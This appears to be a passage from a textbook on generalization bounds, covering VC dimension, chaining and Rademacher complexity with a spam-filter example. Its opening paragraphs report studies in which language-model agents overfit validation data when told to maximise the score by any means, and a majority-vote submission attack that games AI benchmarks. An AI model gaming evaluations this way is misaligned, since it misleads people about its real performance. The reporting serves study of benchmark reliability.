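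The agents' strategies could usually be described briefly. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and no access to the validation data, matched the original model within 5% at 38 of 41 stages. The set of all such descriptions is fixed in advance, so it can serve as H. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin is about 0.06 for 50,000 validation examples, but about 0.20 for 5,000, which is too wide to guarantee much. The bound applies only to the fresh agent's model. It fails if the language model was trained on the validation data, because the class was then not fixed before the data.

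The good behaviour depended on what the agents were told and what they could see. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 stages. Short descriptions did not reproduce these gains.

Adaptive reuse caused more problems for agents that repeatedly replace themselves with a modified version. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), the agents kept whichever of several candidates scored best on a benchmark of 2,000 examples in each round. Nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. The final agents were still much better than the initial ones, so the benchmark was less reliable for judging individual changes than for judging overall progress.

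Modern benchmarks also publish many scores for each model, which weakens the explanation based on the Ladder. A model that is not the best overall may be the best under some weighting of the scores, and each record gives developers information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study sites that report the best result so far under any weighting. For a fixed number of scores per model, the test set must grow only with ln k. Once that number reaches the order of ln k, the test set must grow with √k, as it would if the site reported a score for every adaptively chosen model.

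Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. Each submission sent every question to one of two existing models at random, and the final entry chose between the models by a vote over the successful submissions. The site revealed a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the site revealed only new records in the overall score. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most developers make. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The private testing of chatbot variants before release, described earlier, suggests that some companies have an incentive to try such attacks.

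## Infinite classes of classifiers and the VC dimension

The union bound needs a finite class. If the weights in the office's word-weight filters can be any real numbers, the class is infinite, and so is the margin from the last theorem. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of filters with the number of different ways the filters can label a given set of emails, which is finite for any class. They had drafted the results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Their theorem concerns classification with the right-or-wrong loss.

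### Counting labellings

The growth function m(r) is the largest number of different labellings that H can give to r emails. For fixed true labels, each labelling corresponds to exactly one pattern of right and wrong answers, so m(r) is also the largest number of such patterns. There are 2ʳ ways to label r emails, so m(r) is at most 2ʳ.

The 1971 paper gives two examples at opposite extremes.

- **Rays.** Each email has a score on a line, and each filter picks out the scores that are at most some threshold a. As a moves from left to right past r different scores, it picks them up one at a time, so there are r + 1 labellings.
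- **All open sets in [0,1].** For any r points and any subset of them, small intervals around the points in the subset form an open set that contains those points and no others. There are 2ʳ labellings.

On a sample of 10,000 emails, the infinitely many rays give only 10,001 labellings. Replacing |H| with this number in the union bound is invalid, because filters that agree on the whole sample can have different true risks. In the spam-only mailbox, the filter that memorised the sample and the filter that calls everything spam label the sample identically, but their risks are 1 and 0 respectively. The set of labellings also depends on the sample, so it is not a class fixed in advance.

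### The second-sample argument

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by comparing the sample with a second sample of n emails from the same distribution. The second sample appears only in the proof, so nobody has to collect it. We write L̂′(h) for the fraction of the second sample that h mislabels.

1. **Replace the risk by a frequency.** Suppose the first sample is misleading, so that some filter h has |L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε. Pick one such filter using the first sample alone. The second sample had no influence on the choice, so we can treat h as fixed when we score it there. If n ≥ 2/ε², Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation using the variance, shows that L̂′(h) is within ε/2 of L(h) with probability at least 1/2. In that case L̂(h) and L̂′(h) differ by more than ε/2. So the probability of a misleading first sample is at most twice the probability that,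 for some filter, the two frequencies differ by ε/2 or more.
2. **Count labellings on 2n emails.** The true risk has now disappeared. Whether the frequencies differ depends only on which of the 2n emails each filter gets wrong, and there are at most m(2n) such patterns.
3. **Swap emails at random.** All 2n emails are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging emails between the two samples doesn't change any probability. We can therefore draw the 2n emails first, pair the i-th email of one sample with the i-th of the other, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. For one fixed pattern of mistakes, the difference between the frequencies is then an average of n independent terms. Each is either 0 or equally likely to be +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality for terms with a range of 2 bounds the probability of a difference of ε/2 or more, in either direction,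 by 2exp(−ε²n/8).
4. **Apply the union bound.** For any given 2n emails, the probability that at least one pattern has such a difference is at most 2m(2n)exp(−ε²n/8). This is true whichever 2n emails arrive, so it is also true on average.

Combining this with the factor of two from step 1 gives the theorem. For n ≥ 2/ε²,

P( sup |L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−ε²n/8).

The union bound is valid in step 4 because the list of patterns depends on which 2n emails arrived but not on how the coin flips divide them. The original proof averages over all (2n)! orderings of the emails instead of swapping pairs, and omits the last calculation as "simple but long".

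Solving for ε, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( 8 ln(4m(2n)/δ) / n ).

This margin tends to zero whenever ln m(2n) grows more slowly than n. For a class that can label any number of emails in every possible way, ln m(2n) is 2n ln 2, so the margin is always above 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### The VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it can give them every possible labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

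Rays have VC dimension 1. They can include or exclude any single score, but with two scores no ray can include the higher one and leave out the lower. Lines in the plane, each classifying points by which side they fall on, have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other two. In k dimensions, half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary) have VC dimension k + 1. The office's filters, with 5,000 word weights and a threshold, therefore have VC dimension 5,001.

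In these examples the VC dimension is about equal to the number of parameters, but this is not true in general. The class of classifiers that label x by whether sin(tx) is positive has a single parameter, t, and infinite VC dimension.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the growth function has only two possible kinds of behaviour. Either it equals 2ʳ for every r, or it is at most a polynomial in r. No class has a growth function like 2 to the power √r, which lies between the two. In its modern form, the result for a class of finite VC dimension d is

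m(r) ≤ C(r,0) + C(r,1) + … + C(r,d) ≤ (er/d)ᵈ, for r ≥ d,

where C(r,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of r. The original bound was r to the power d + 1, plus 1, so its exponent was one too high. For rays it gives r² + 1 instead of r + 1.

The proof adds one point at a time.

1. Take r points and look at the labellings of the first r − 1. Suppose a of them extend to the last point in only one way, and b extend in both ways. Then there are a + b labellings of the first r − 1 points and a + 2b of all r.
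2. The a + b labellings come from a class of VC dimension at most d on r − 1 points.
3. Suppose the b labellings that extend both ways shattered d of the first r − 1 points. Adding the last point would give d + 1 shattered points, which is impossible. So these b labellings have VC dimension at most d − 1.
4. The maximum for (d, r) is therefore at most the maximum for (d, r − 1) plus the maximum for (d − 1, r − 1). This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and it leads to the sum above.

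For half-spaces, Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings directly by treating each filter as a point and each email as a boundary. A filter in their family has a vector of weights φ and picks out the emails x whose weighted sum with φ is at least 1. Each email therefore divides the space of weights into those that pick it out and those that don't. The boundaries from r emails cut this space into cells, and all the weights in one cell give the same labelling. In k dimensions, r flat boundaries make at most C(r,0) + … + C(r,k) cells. Their family has VC dimension k rather than k + 1 because the threshold is fixed at 1.

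With a finite VC dimension d, the margin is of order √(d ln(n/d)/n), which does not depend on the number of filters. Because the constants are large, the theorem requires about 196 million emails to guarantee a margin of 0.05 for the office's word-weight filters. The earlier bound, which counted the filters with weights stored as 32-bit numbers, required 22 million.

### The exact condition for a given distribution

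The growth function takes the worst possible set of points, so the theorem holds for every data distribution. On a particular distribution, the uniform deviation can tend to zero even if the VC dimension is infinite. The 1971 paper gives the exact condition. Let N be the number of labellings that H gives to the n emails actually in the sample, and let S(n) be the expected value of log₂ N, which the paper calls the entropy of the class. The uniform deviation tends to zero in probability if and only if

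S(n)/n → 0.

The ratio S(n)/n always has a limit c between 0 and 1. If c = 0, then for large n almost all samples of 2n emails have at most 2^(ε²n/8) labellings. Multiplying this bound by the factor exp(−ε²n/8) from the second-sample argument gives (2/e)^(ε²n/8). Since e is greater than 2, this tends to 0 as n grows.

If c > 0, the counting argument for the growth function shows that on nearly every sample of 2n emails the class shatters some fixed fraction of them. However we split the sample into halves, some classifier in the class picks out every shattered email in the first half and none in the second. The other emails it picks out divide roughly evenly between the halves. The fractions it picks out in the two halves therefore differ by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows, so at least one of them must be far from the true probability that it picks out an email.

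The open sets in [0,1] have infinite VC dimension and illustrate both cases. If the data are spread evenly over the interval, S(n)/n is 1. For any sample, an open set made of tiny intervals around the sample points has a frequency of 1 and a probability close to 0, so the deviation does not tend to zero. If the data take only 50 different values, there are at most 2⁵⁰ labellings, so S(n) never exceeds 50 and the deviation tends to zero.

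The office usually can't check this condition because it doesn't know its data distribution. A finite VC dimension guarantees convergence for every distribution, and for classifiers it is equivalent to learnability.

### What it costs to cover every ray

Rays are a good test of the theorem because their exact behaviour is known. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, m(2n) is 20,001 and the margin is

√( 8 ln(4 × 20,001/0.05) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.107.

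The largest deviation over all rays is also the largest distance between the true distribution function of the scores and the one measured from the sample. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the probability that this distance exceeds ε is at most C · exp(−2nε²), without giving the constant C. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that C can be 2, and that no smaller constant works. This is the inequality that covered all the spam thresholds at once, and its margin here is

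√( ln(2/0.05) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136,

which is again Hoeffding's two-sided margin for one fixed ray, and about an eighth of 0.107.

This factor of eight has two sources. If the exponent in the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem were 2ε²n, as in Hoeffding's inequality, instead of ε²n/8, the margin would be 0.027, so the weaker exponent accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about two comes from treating the 20,001 labellings as if they were unrelated.

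Rays with nearby thresholds have similar gaps. Two rays that differ on 1% of mail typically have gaps about 0.001 apart, while the gap of a ray that covers half of all mail is typically about 0.005 in size. Adding more thresholds between existing ones therefore hardly changes the largest deviation. For a ray that covers half of all mail, the probability that its risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than 0.0122 is about 0.7%. The probability that this happens for at least one ray is 5%, only seven times as high.

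The two margins both equal 0.0136 partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, while Massart's bound is almost exact. Even for the ray that covers half of all mail, the actual 95% margin is about 0.0098. Course notes from MIT give the limiting probability as an infinite series whose first term is Massart's bound, and at δ = 0.05 the remaining terms change the probability by less than one in a million. A margin that holds for every ray at once is therefore about 40% wider than the actual margin for the ray that covers half of all mail.

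The weaker exponent is an artifact of the proof, and later work has improved it. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) changed three things in the second-sample argument.

- Step 1 halves ε because it requires the second frequency to be close to the risk. They require only that the second sample contain at least the expected number of mistakes, which has probability above 1/4 unless the risk is tiny, so ε stays whole.
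- They let the second sample be larger than the first, which makes it less noisy. This enlarges the growth function, but only its logarithm matters.
- They replace the exponential bound in step 3 with the exact probability that a random division of the emails is so uneven.

For the rays, a second sample of 90,000 emails lowers the one-sided margin to about 0.030 or less. The word-weight filters would need about 12 million emails instead of 196 million, also fewer than the 22 million obtained by counting 32-bit weights.

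### Chaining

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality relies on special features of the line. Chaining is a more general way to use overlap, and it removes the factor ln(n/d) from the margin for every class of finite VC dimension. According to *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014), Kolmogorov introduced the technique and Dudley first applied it to deviations of this kind.

Grouping similar filters, as with the million spam thresholds, uses their overlap at only one scale. Smaller groups keep each filter closer to its group's representative but require more representatives. Making this distance as small as the margin, which is of order 1/√n, takes so many representatives that the bound contains log n again. Chaining avoids this trade-off by using groups of many sizes at once.

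For rays, we can cut the range of scores into two blocks that each hold half of all mail, then into four blocks that each hold a quarter, and so on. Any ray is a union of such blocks, with at most one of each size, so its gap is the sum of their gaps. We then apply the union bound only to the blocks of one size at a time. For n = 10,000, the worst block of each size has roughly the following gap.

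| Share of mail in each block | Number of blocks | Gap of the worst block |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.007 |
| 1/64 | 64 | 0.004 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 0.001 |

There are many small blocks, but each contains so little mail that its gap can't be large. As the blocks get smaller, the fluctuations shrink much faster than the logarithm of the number of blocks grows, so the sum over all block sizes converges. The sum is about 0.05 for this sample and shrinks like 1/√n as n grows, with no logarithmic factor.

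A general class has no blocks, so chaining uses covers. A cover at radius r is a set of representatives such that every filter in H disagrees with at least one representative on at most a fraction r of the emails. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) describe the steps of chaining in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*.

1. Take covers at smaller and smaller radii, starting with a single representative for the whole class.
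2. For each filter, choose its representative in each cover. The filter is then the sum of the first representative, the differences between successive representatives (the links of the chain) and a small remainder.
3. At each level there are finitely many links, at most the product of the sizes of two successive covers. Each link is nonzero only on the small share of emails where two representatives disagree, so its gap fluctuates little.
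4. Apply the union bound, or a similar bound for finite sets, to the links at each level, and add up the levels.

The sum converges only if the covers aren't too large. Haussler proved that a class of VC dimension d has a cover at radius r with at most (C/r)ᵈ members, where C is a constant. This number doesn't depend on n. Rebeschini, in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, gives a short argument for a slightly weaker bound. Let M be the largest number of filters such that any two disagree on more than a fraction r of the emails. These filters form a cover, since otherwise we could add another. If we draw (2/r) ln M emails at random, then with positive probability every two of the M filters disagree on at least one of them. So M is at most the growth function at (2/r) ln M, which is at most a polynomial in ln M. Since M grows faster than any polynomial in ln M, it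 can't exceed a number that depends only on r and d.

With these covers, the links at disagreement 2⁻ⁱ contribute on the order of √(2⁻ⁱ · d · i/n) to the deviation, and these contributions sum to a constant times √(d/n). A margin of ε therefore requires on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, compared with (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² under the 1971 argument. Alon and colleagues note that the smaller order is the best possible in the worst case.

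The better rate has so far been of little practical use because the constants from chaining are very large. Leboeuf and colleagues calculated that one standard chaining bound becomes tighter than Vapnik's bound, which contains a logarithm, only when n is around 10³³⁵ times d.

Alon and colleagues also extended the optimal rate to functions with values between −1 and 1. A labelling is now a choice of "high" or "low" at each point, where high and low values must differ by at least a scale γ. The largest number of points on which the class can realise every such choice is its fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. If this is d, then order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples give a margin of γ + ε. Earlier results had either a larger multiple of γ or extra logarithms. The γ can't be removed in general, because functions that vary by slightly less than γ don't count towards the dimension. A class may contain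 every such function, including one that is low on all the sample points and high everywhere else.

### Bounds that shrink with the error

The margins so far are the same for a filter that mislabels 1% of the sample and one that mislabels 40%. For finite classes, a bound that depends on the risk was much better for accurate filters, and the second-sample argument gives a similar bound for VC classes. Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, state the version that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1974, with constants that Anthony and Shawe-Taylor obtained in 1993. It implies

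P( sup (L(h) − L̂(h)) / √L(h) > ε ) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nε²/4).

The improvement comes from the swapping step. Swapping a pair of emails changes the difference between the frequencies only if the filter misclassifies exactly one of the two emails. A filter with few mistakes has few such pairs, so its two frequencies can't differ by much.

With A = 4 ln(4m(2n)/δ)/n, solving for the risk gives, for every h in H,

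L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + A/2 + √( A·L̂(h) + A²/4 ).

The following table compares the bounds on the risk of a ray for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Mistakes on 10,000 emails | 1971 theorem | Bound that depends on the risk | Massart's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 600 | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| 3,000 | 0.407 | 0.344 | 0.314 |

For filters that make few mistakes, the risk-dependent bound is tighter than even Massart's inequality, although this bound still treats the labellings as unrelated. Panchenko's *Some extensions of an inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis* describes the risk-dependent bound as interpolating between a rate of 1/n at zero error and 1/√n at large error.

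Bartlett and Lugosi extended the inequality to losses in [0,1] and showed that, up to logarithms and the size of the class, ERM's excess risk falls below ε with a number of examples on the order of the larger of L(h*)/ε² and 1/ε. When L(h*), the risk of the best predictor in the class, is close to zero, halving the excess risk takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much.

### Where half-spaces need the logarithm

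Chaining also improves the bounds that depend on the error, but it doesn't remove the logarithm from them completely. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, start from the best general bound of this type. For a class of VC dimension d, the gap of every h is at most a constant times

√( L̂(h) · (d ln(e/L̂(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

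For a filter that errs on a fixed share of the sample, such as 30%, ln(e/L̂(h)) is a small constant and the bound has the rate that chaining gives. For a filter with no mistakes on the sample, only the second term remains, and it contains ln(n/d). Earlier work showed that this factor is unavoidable for some classes. Kontorovich and Larsen asked whether this holds for half-spaces, perhaps the most widely used class.

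In two or more dimensions, a half-space that makes no mistakes on the sample can have a risk of order ln(n)/n if its boundary can be anywhere. In the plane, suppose the data consist of 1,400 equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle, all with the same true label. For each point, there is a line that separates it from all the others. In a sample of n = 10,000, each point appears about seven times on average, but with probability about two-thirds at least one point doesn't appear at all. The half-plane that mislabels only this missing point makes no mistakes on the sample and has a risk of 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007, seven times 1/n. In general, we can put roughly n/ln n points on the circle and still expect to miss one, which gives a risk of order ln(n)/n.

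In d dimensions, Kontorovich and Larsen place one such circle in each of d/2 separate pairs of coordinates. A single half-space can cut one point off every circle, which gives a risk of order d ln(n/d)/n. For half-spaces that make mistakes, a similar construction uses points that appear less often than expected, rather than points missing from the sample. The resulting gap matches the first term of the bound, including its logarithm.

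The answer changes if the lines in the plane must pass through the origin. Such a line cannot cut a single point off a circle around the origin, because it always splits the circle in half. If one of these lines gives the true labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such line that makes no mistakes on the sample has a risk of at most ln(2/δ)/n.

1. The label that such a line gives a point depends only on the point's direction, so we can describe each line by its angle.
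2. Rotate the line clockwise away from the true one. The two lines disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, which grow as the rotation continues. Each pair of wedges contains all the smaller ones.
3. Stop when the wedges first contain a share ε of the data. Any line further round with no mistakes on the sample requires these particular wedges to contain no sample points, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.
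4. The same holds for anticlockwise rotation, so the total probability is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 2exp(−nε). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.00037, compared with about 0.006 from the 1974 inequality. For a single filter fixed in advance, the bound is ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.00030, so covering infinitely many lines adds only 0.00007. Like the rays, the wedges are nested, and the proof needs only one event for each direction. This exception doesn't extend to three dimensions. If each point in the plane is given a third coordinate equal to 1, half-spaces through the origin can classify the points as any line would, so the bound again includes the logarithm of n.

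If no line gives the true labels exactly, Kontorovich and Larsen first consider lines through the origin whose risks lie within a factor of two of each other, such as between 1/16 and 1/8. Any two of these can disagree on only a small share of the data, because each is rarely wrong. So they all agree outside one small pair of wedges, where a single fixed line represents them all. Within each such band of risks, the gap is at most a constant times

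√( L̂(h) · ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ)/n,

with no logarithm of n or of the risk.

To cover every line, we have to cover every band. About log₂ n bands matter, since below a risk of 1/n the second term dominates. A union bound over the bands replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1/δ) + ln ln n. The added term is very small, about 2.2 for 10,000 examples and 3.0 for a billion, but Kontorovich and Larsen proved that no better argument can remove it.

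Their example uses evenly spaced points on a circle and lines rotated by angles that grow by a constant factor each time. Each rotation adds a new group of mislabelled points, much larger than all the previous groups together. The number of sample points in each group fluctuates almost independently of the others, so each group is a nearly separate chance of a large shortfall. The worst of N independent fluctuations is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, and the number of groups is of order ln n, which produces the ln ln n. As far as they know, this is the first proof that a guarantee for all levels of risk must be looser than a guarantee for one level. General VC bounds don't show this difference, because their term ln(e/L̂(h)) is already larger than what the union bound over the bands adds.

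The same pattern holds for rays. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* includes a version of the inequality for any chosen interval of thresholds. For the rays that cover at most 1% of mail, this version lowers the one-sided margin at n = 10,000 from 0.0122 to about 0.0025, with no extra term. A second version gives every ray a margin that depends on that ray's probability, and its bound includes the logarithm of the number of levels, which is again of order ln ln n.

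## Bounded differences and Rademacher complexity

Counting labellings works for classifiers because they can label a given sample in only finitely many ways. But if a filter outputs a real-valued score and the loss varies smoothly with it, even one email can produce infinitely many losses. Another approach, which works for any loss in [0,1], splits the uniform deviation U into its mean E[U] and its random fluctuation around that mean. The fluctuation is small for every class, so the choice of class matters only through the mean.

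### The deviation stays close to its mean

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent examples that no single example can change much. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use it in this form. If replacing the i-th example changes g(z₁, …, zₙ) by at most cᵢ, then for any t > 0

P( g − E[g] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

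The uniform deviation is such a function.

1. Replace one of the n emails with any other. The risk L(h) doesn't change, and the empirical risk L̂(h) changes by at most 1/n because the loss lies in [0,1].
2. Every gap L(h) − L̂(h) therefore moves by at most 1/n, so their supremum also moves by at most 1/n.
3. With every cᵢ equal to 1/n, the sum of squares is 1/n and the bound is exp(−2nt²).

So with probability at least 1 − δ,

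U ≤ E[U] + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term is Hoeffding's margin for one fixed filter. At δ = 0.05, it is 0.039 for 1,000 emails and 0.012 for 10,000. If H has one member, E[U] is zero and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof sketch in Nagler's notes reveals the emails one at a time and tracks the expected value of g given the emails so far. Each email changes this expectation by an amount that has mean zero and lies in an interval of length cᵢ. The exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each change in turn.

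For the thousand guessing filters and 1,000 emails, E[U] is about 0.051, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a 95% bound of 0.090. The true 95% value is about 0.061, and the union bound gives 0.070. McDiarmid's inequality allows U to fluctuate as much as a single filter's gap does, but the largest of a thousand independent gaps fluctuates only about a third as much.

The inequality also doesn't show that the mean is small. For the class that memorises spam, U is 1 on every sample, so its mean is 1 even though it never fluctuates.

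### Symmetrisation with random signs

E[U] depends on the unknown data distribution. The next step replaces it with a measure of how well the class can fit noise. Let F be a set of functions on examples, such as the losses of the filters in H. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity of F is

Rad(F) = E[ sup (1/n) · (σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) ], over all f in F,

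where the expectation is over both the sample and the signs. A single function has complexity zero, because the signs cancel on average. A large class is likely to contain a function that happens to be high where the signs are plus and low where they are minus.

If F is the set of losses, then E[U] ≤ 2·Rad(F). The proof uses a hypothetical second sample, as in the argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, but keeps the random signs instead of counting labellings.

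1. Replace the risk L(h) with the expected value of L̂′(h), the empirical risk on the second sample.
2. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. So E[U] ≤ E[ sup (L̂′(h) − L̂(h)) ].
3. This difference is an average of n terms, ℓ(h, zᵢ′) − ℓ(h, zᵢ). Swapping zᵢ with zᵢ′ changes the sign of the i-th term but not the distribution of the two samples. We can therefore multiply each term by σᵢ without changing the expectation.
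4. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The second-sample losses and the first-sample losses each contribute Rad(F).

The same argument, with some loss, also gives a bound in the other direction. The mean of the two-sided deviation is at least Rad(F)/2 − 1/(4√n), so the two-sided deviation tends to zero exactly when the complexity does. Nagler's similar lower bound for the one-sided deviation U is false in general. In the spam-only mailbox, U is zero for the class whose filters each label a finite list of emails genuine. The complexity of this class is 1/2, because for any signs, some filter errs on exactly the emails with a plus sign. A small complexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small U.

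For classifiers that answer +1 or −1, the bound 2·Rad(F) simplifies to Rad(H), the complexity of the predictions themselves, which is

Rad(H) = 1 − 2·E[ lowest error rate in H on random labels ].

A class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1, so the bound is vacuous. The best of the thousand guessing filters has an average error of 44.9% on random labels, so the complexity is about 0.102. This is twice the true E[U], because steps 2 and 4 of the symmetrisation proof each increase the bound by a factor of about √2 here. The largest difference between the two empirical risks averages about 0.072, since the second sample adds noise, and taking the two suprema separately raises this to 0.102.

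### Estimating the complexity from the sample

Unlike U, the Rademacher complexity doesn't involve the unknown risks, so we can estimate it. The empirical Rademacher complexity keeps the sample fixed and averages only over the signs. Changing one email moves it by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. Allowing a failure probability of δ/2 for each use gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

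U ≤ 2 · (empirical complexity of the losses) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For a classifier, the office can estimate the complexity by replacing the true labels with coin tosses, training on them and recording the lowest error rate it can reach. Bartlett and Mendelson show that even a single draw of the random labels gives an estimate accurate to within order 1/√n. If the best filter has an average error of 47% on random labels for 10,000 emails, the complexity is 1 − 2(0.47) = 0.06. Adding the other term, 0.041, gives a total of 0.101.

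Finding the filter that makes the fewest mistakes is computationally hard for many classes. A training program that stops at 48% mistakes when 47% is possible gives an estimate of 0.04, which is too low, so the resulting bound would be invalid. Nagler adds that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for scoring, gives much better estimates of the gap in practice.

Rademacher complexity depends on the data, whereas the VC dimension is determined by the worst possible set of points. If every email in the mailbox were identical, any class of classifiers would have a Rademacher complexity of at most 1/√n.

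### Massart's lemma

For a finite set, there is a simple upper bound. List the n outputs of each predictor on the sample as a vector, and let A be the set of these vectors. If the mean square of the entries of each vector is at most r², then the average over the signs of the best match is at most

r · √( 2 ln|A| / n ).

The proof is a version of the union bound for averages. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and each exponential has a bounded mean because the signs are independent. Taking the logarithm of the sum gives the ln|A| term.

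For 1,000 guessing filters and 1,000 emails, the lemma gives 0.118, close to the true complexity of 0.102. With the confidence term, the bound on U is 0.156, more than twice the 0.070 from the ordinary union bound. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* make the same comparison for the excess risk and find the same rate with a larger constant. So the new method doesn't improve the bound for a small finite class.

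It does better for infinite classes, because A only needs to contain the distinct labellings of the sample. Rays give 10,001 labellings of 10,000 emails, so the complexity is at most 0.043. Adding the confidence term of 0.012 gives a bound of 0.055, about half the 0.107 from the 1971 theorem.

The complexity of the rays is smaller still. The ray that best matches a sequence of random signs stops where the running total of the signs is highest. For 10,000 signs the highest total averages about 80, so the complexity is about 0.016 and the bound on U is about 0.028. That bound is still a little over twice the exact one-sided margin of 0.0122.

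### The contraction lemma

The bounds so far concern the class of losses, but the scores that the filters produce are usually easier to analyse. The loss is called c-Lipschitz if changing a score by some amount never changes the loss by more than c times that amount. For such a loss, the complexity of the losses is at most c times the complexity of the scores, by the contraction lemma.

The proof replaces losses with scores one email at a time. With the other signs fixed, averaging over σᵢ = +1 and σᵢ = −1 gives half the largest value, over pairs of filters, of an expression that includes the difference between their losses on email i. That difference is at most c times the absolute difference between their scores. We can drop the absolute value because the two filters can be swapped. Repeating the step for all n emails gives the lemma.

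The logistic loss and the hinge loss max(1 − m, 0) both have c = 1. The margin m is the score times the label, which is +1 for spam and −1 for genuine. The right-or-wrong loss jumps when the score crosses zero, so no finite c works for real-valued scores.

Bartlett and Mendelson avoid this by using a bounded Lipschitz function that is never below the right-or-wrong loss. One choice is the ramp loss. It is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is 1/γ-Lipschitz, and its average on the sample is at most the fraction of emails with a margin below γ. Every filter in the class then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

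L(h) ≤ (average ramp loss on the sample) + (2/γ) · Rad(scores) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

### Linear predictors with bounded weights

Suppose each email is represented by a vector x of length at most R, and each filter scores it by the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with a weight vector w of length at most W. The Rademacher complexity of the scores on n emails is then at most WR/√n.

1. The signed average of the scores equals the inner product of w with the vector (1/n)(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ).
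2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most W times the length of that vector, whatever w is.
3. The mean length is at most the square root of the mean squared length.
4. When we expand the square, the terms with two different emails have mean zero because their signs are independent. What remains is the sum of the squared lengths divided by n², which is at most R²/n.

The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the bound. Only the inequality in the third step can lose much, and it loses at most a factor of √2 by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality.

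Suppose the emails and weights have length at most 1, the ramp margin is γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The complexity of the scores is at most 1/100, so the complexity term is (2/0.1) × 0.01 = 0.2. The confidence term is 0.012. If 5% of the sample emails have a margin below 0.1, the filter's risk is at most 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.262 with 95% confidence. Bartlett and Mendelson's original theorem gives a complexity term of 0.4, because it uses a version of the contraction lemma with an extra factor of two.

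| Ramp margin γ | Complexity term, n = 10,000 | Complexity term, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A wider margin lowers the complexity term but raises the ramp loss, since more emails then fall inside the margin. The office must fix γ before seeing the data or divide δ among several candidate values of γ.

At γ = 0.1, about 180,000 emails bring the two terms down to 0.05 in total, whether the filter uses 5,000 words or 5 million. The sharper VC argument required about 12 million emails for the 5,000-word filters. The two guarantees differ, however, because the new bound compares the risk with the ramp loss. If most emails lie close to the boundary, the ramp loss is high and the bound is useless even for a filter that makes no mistakes.

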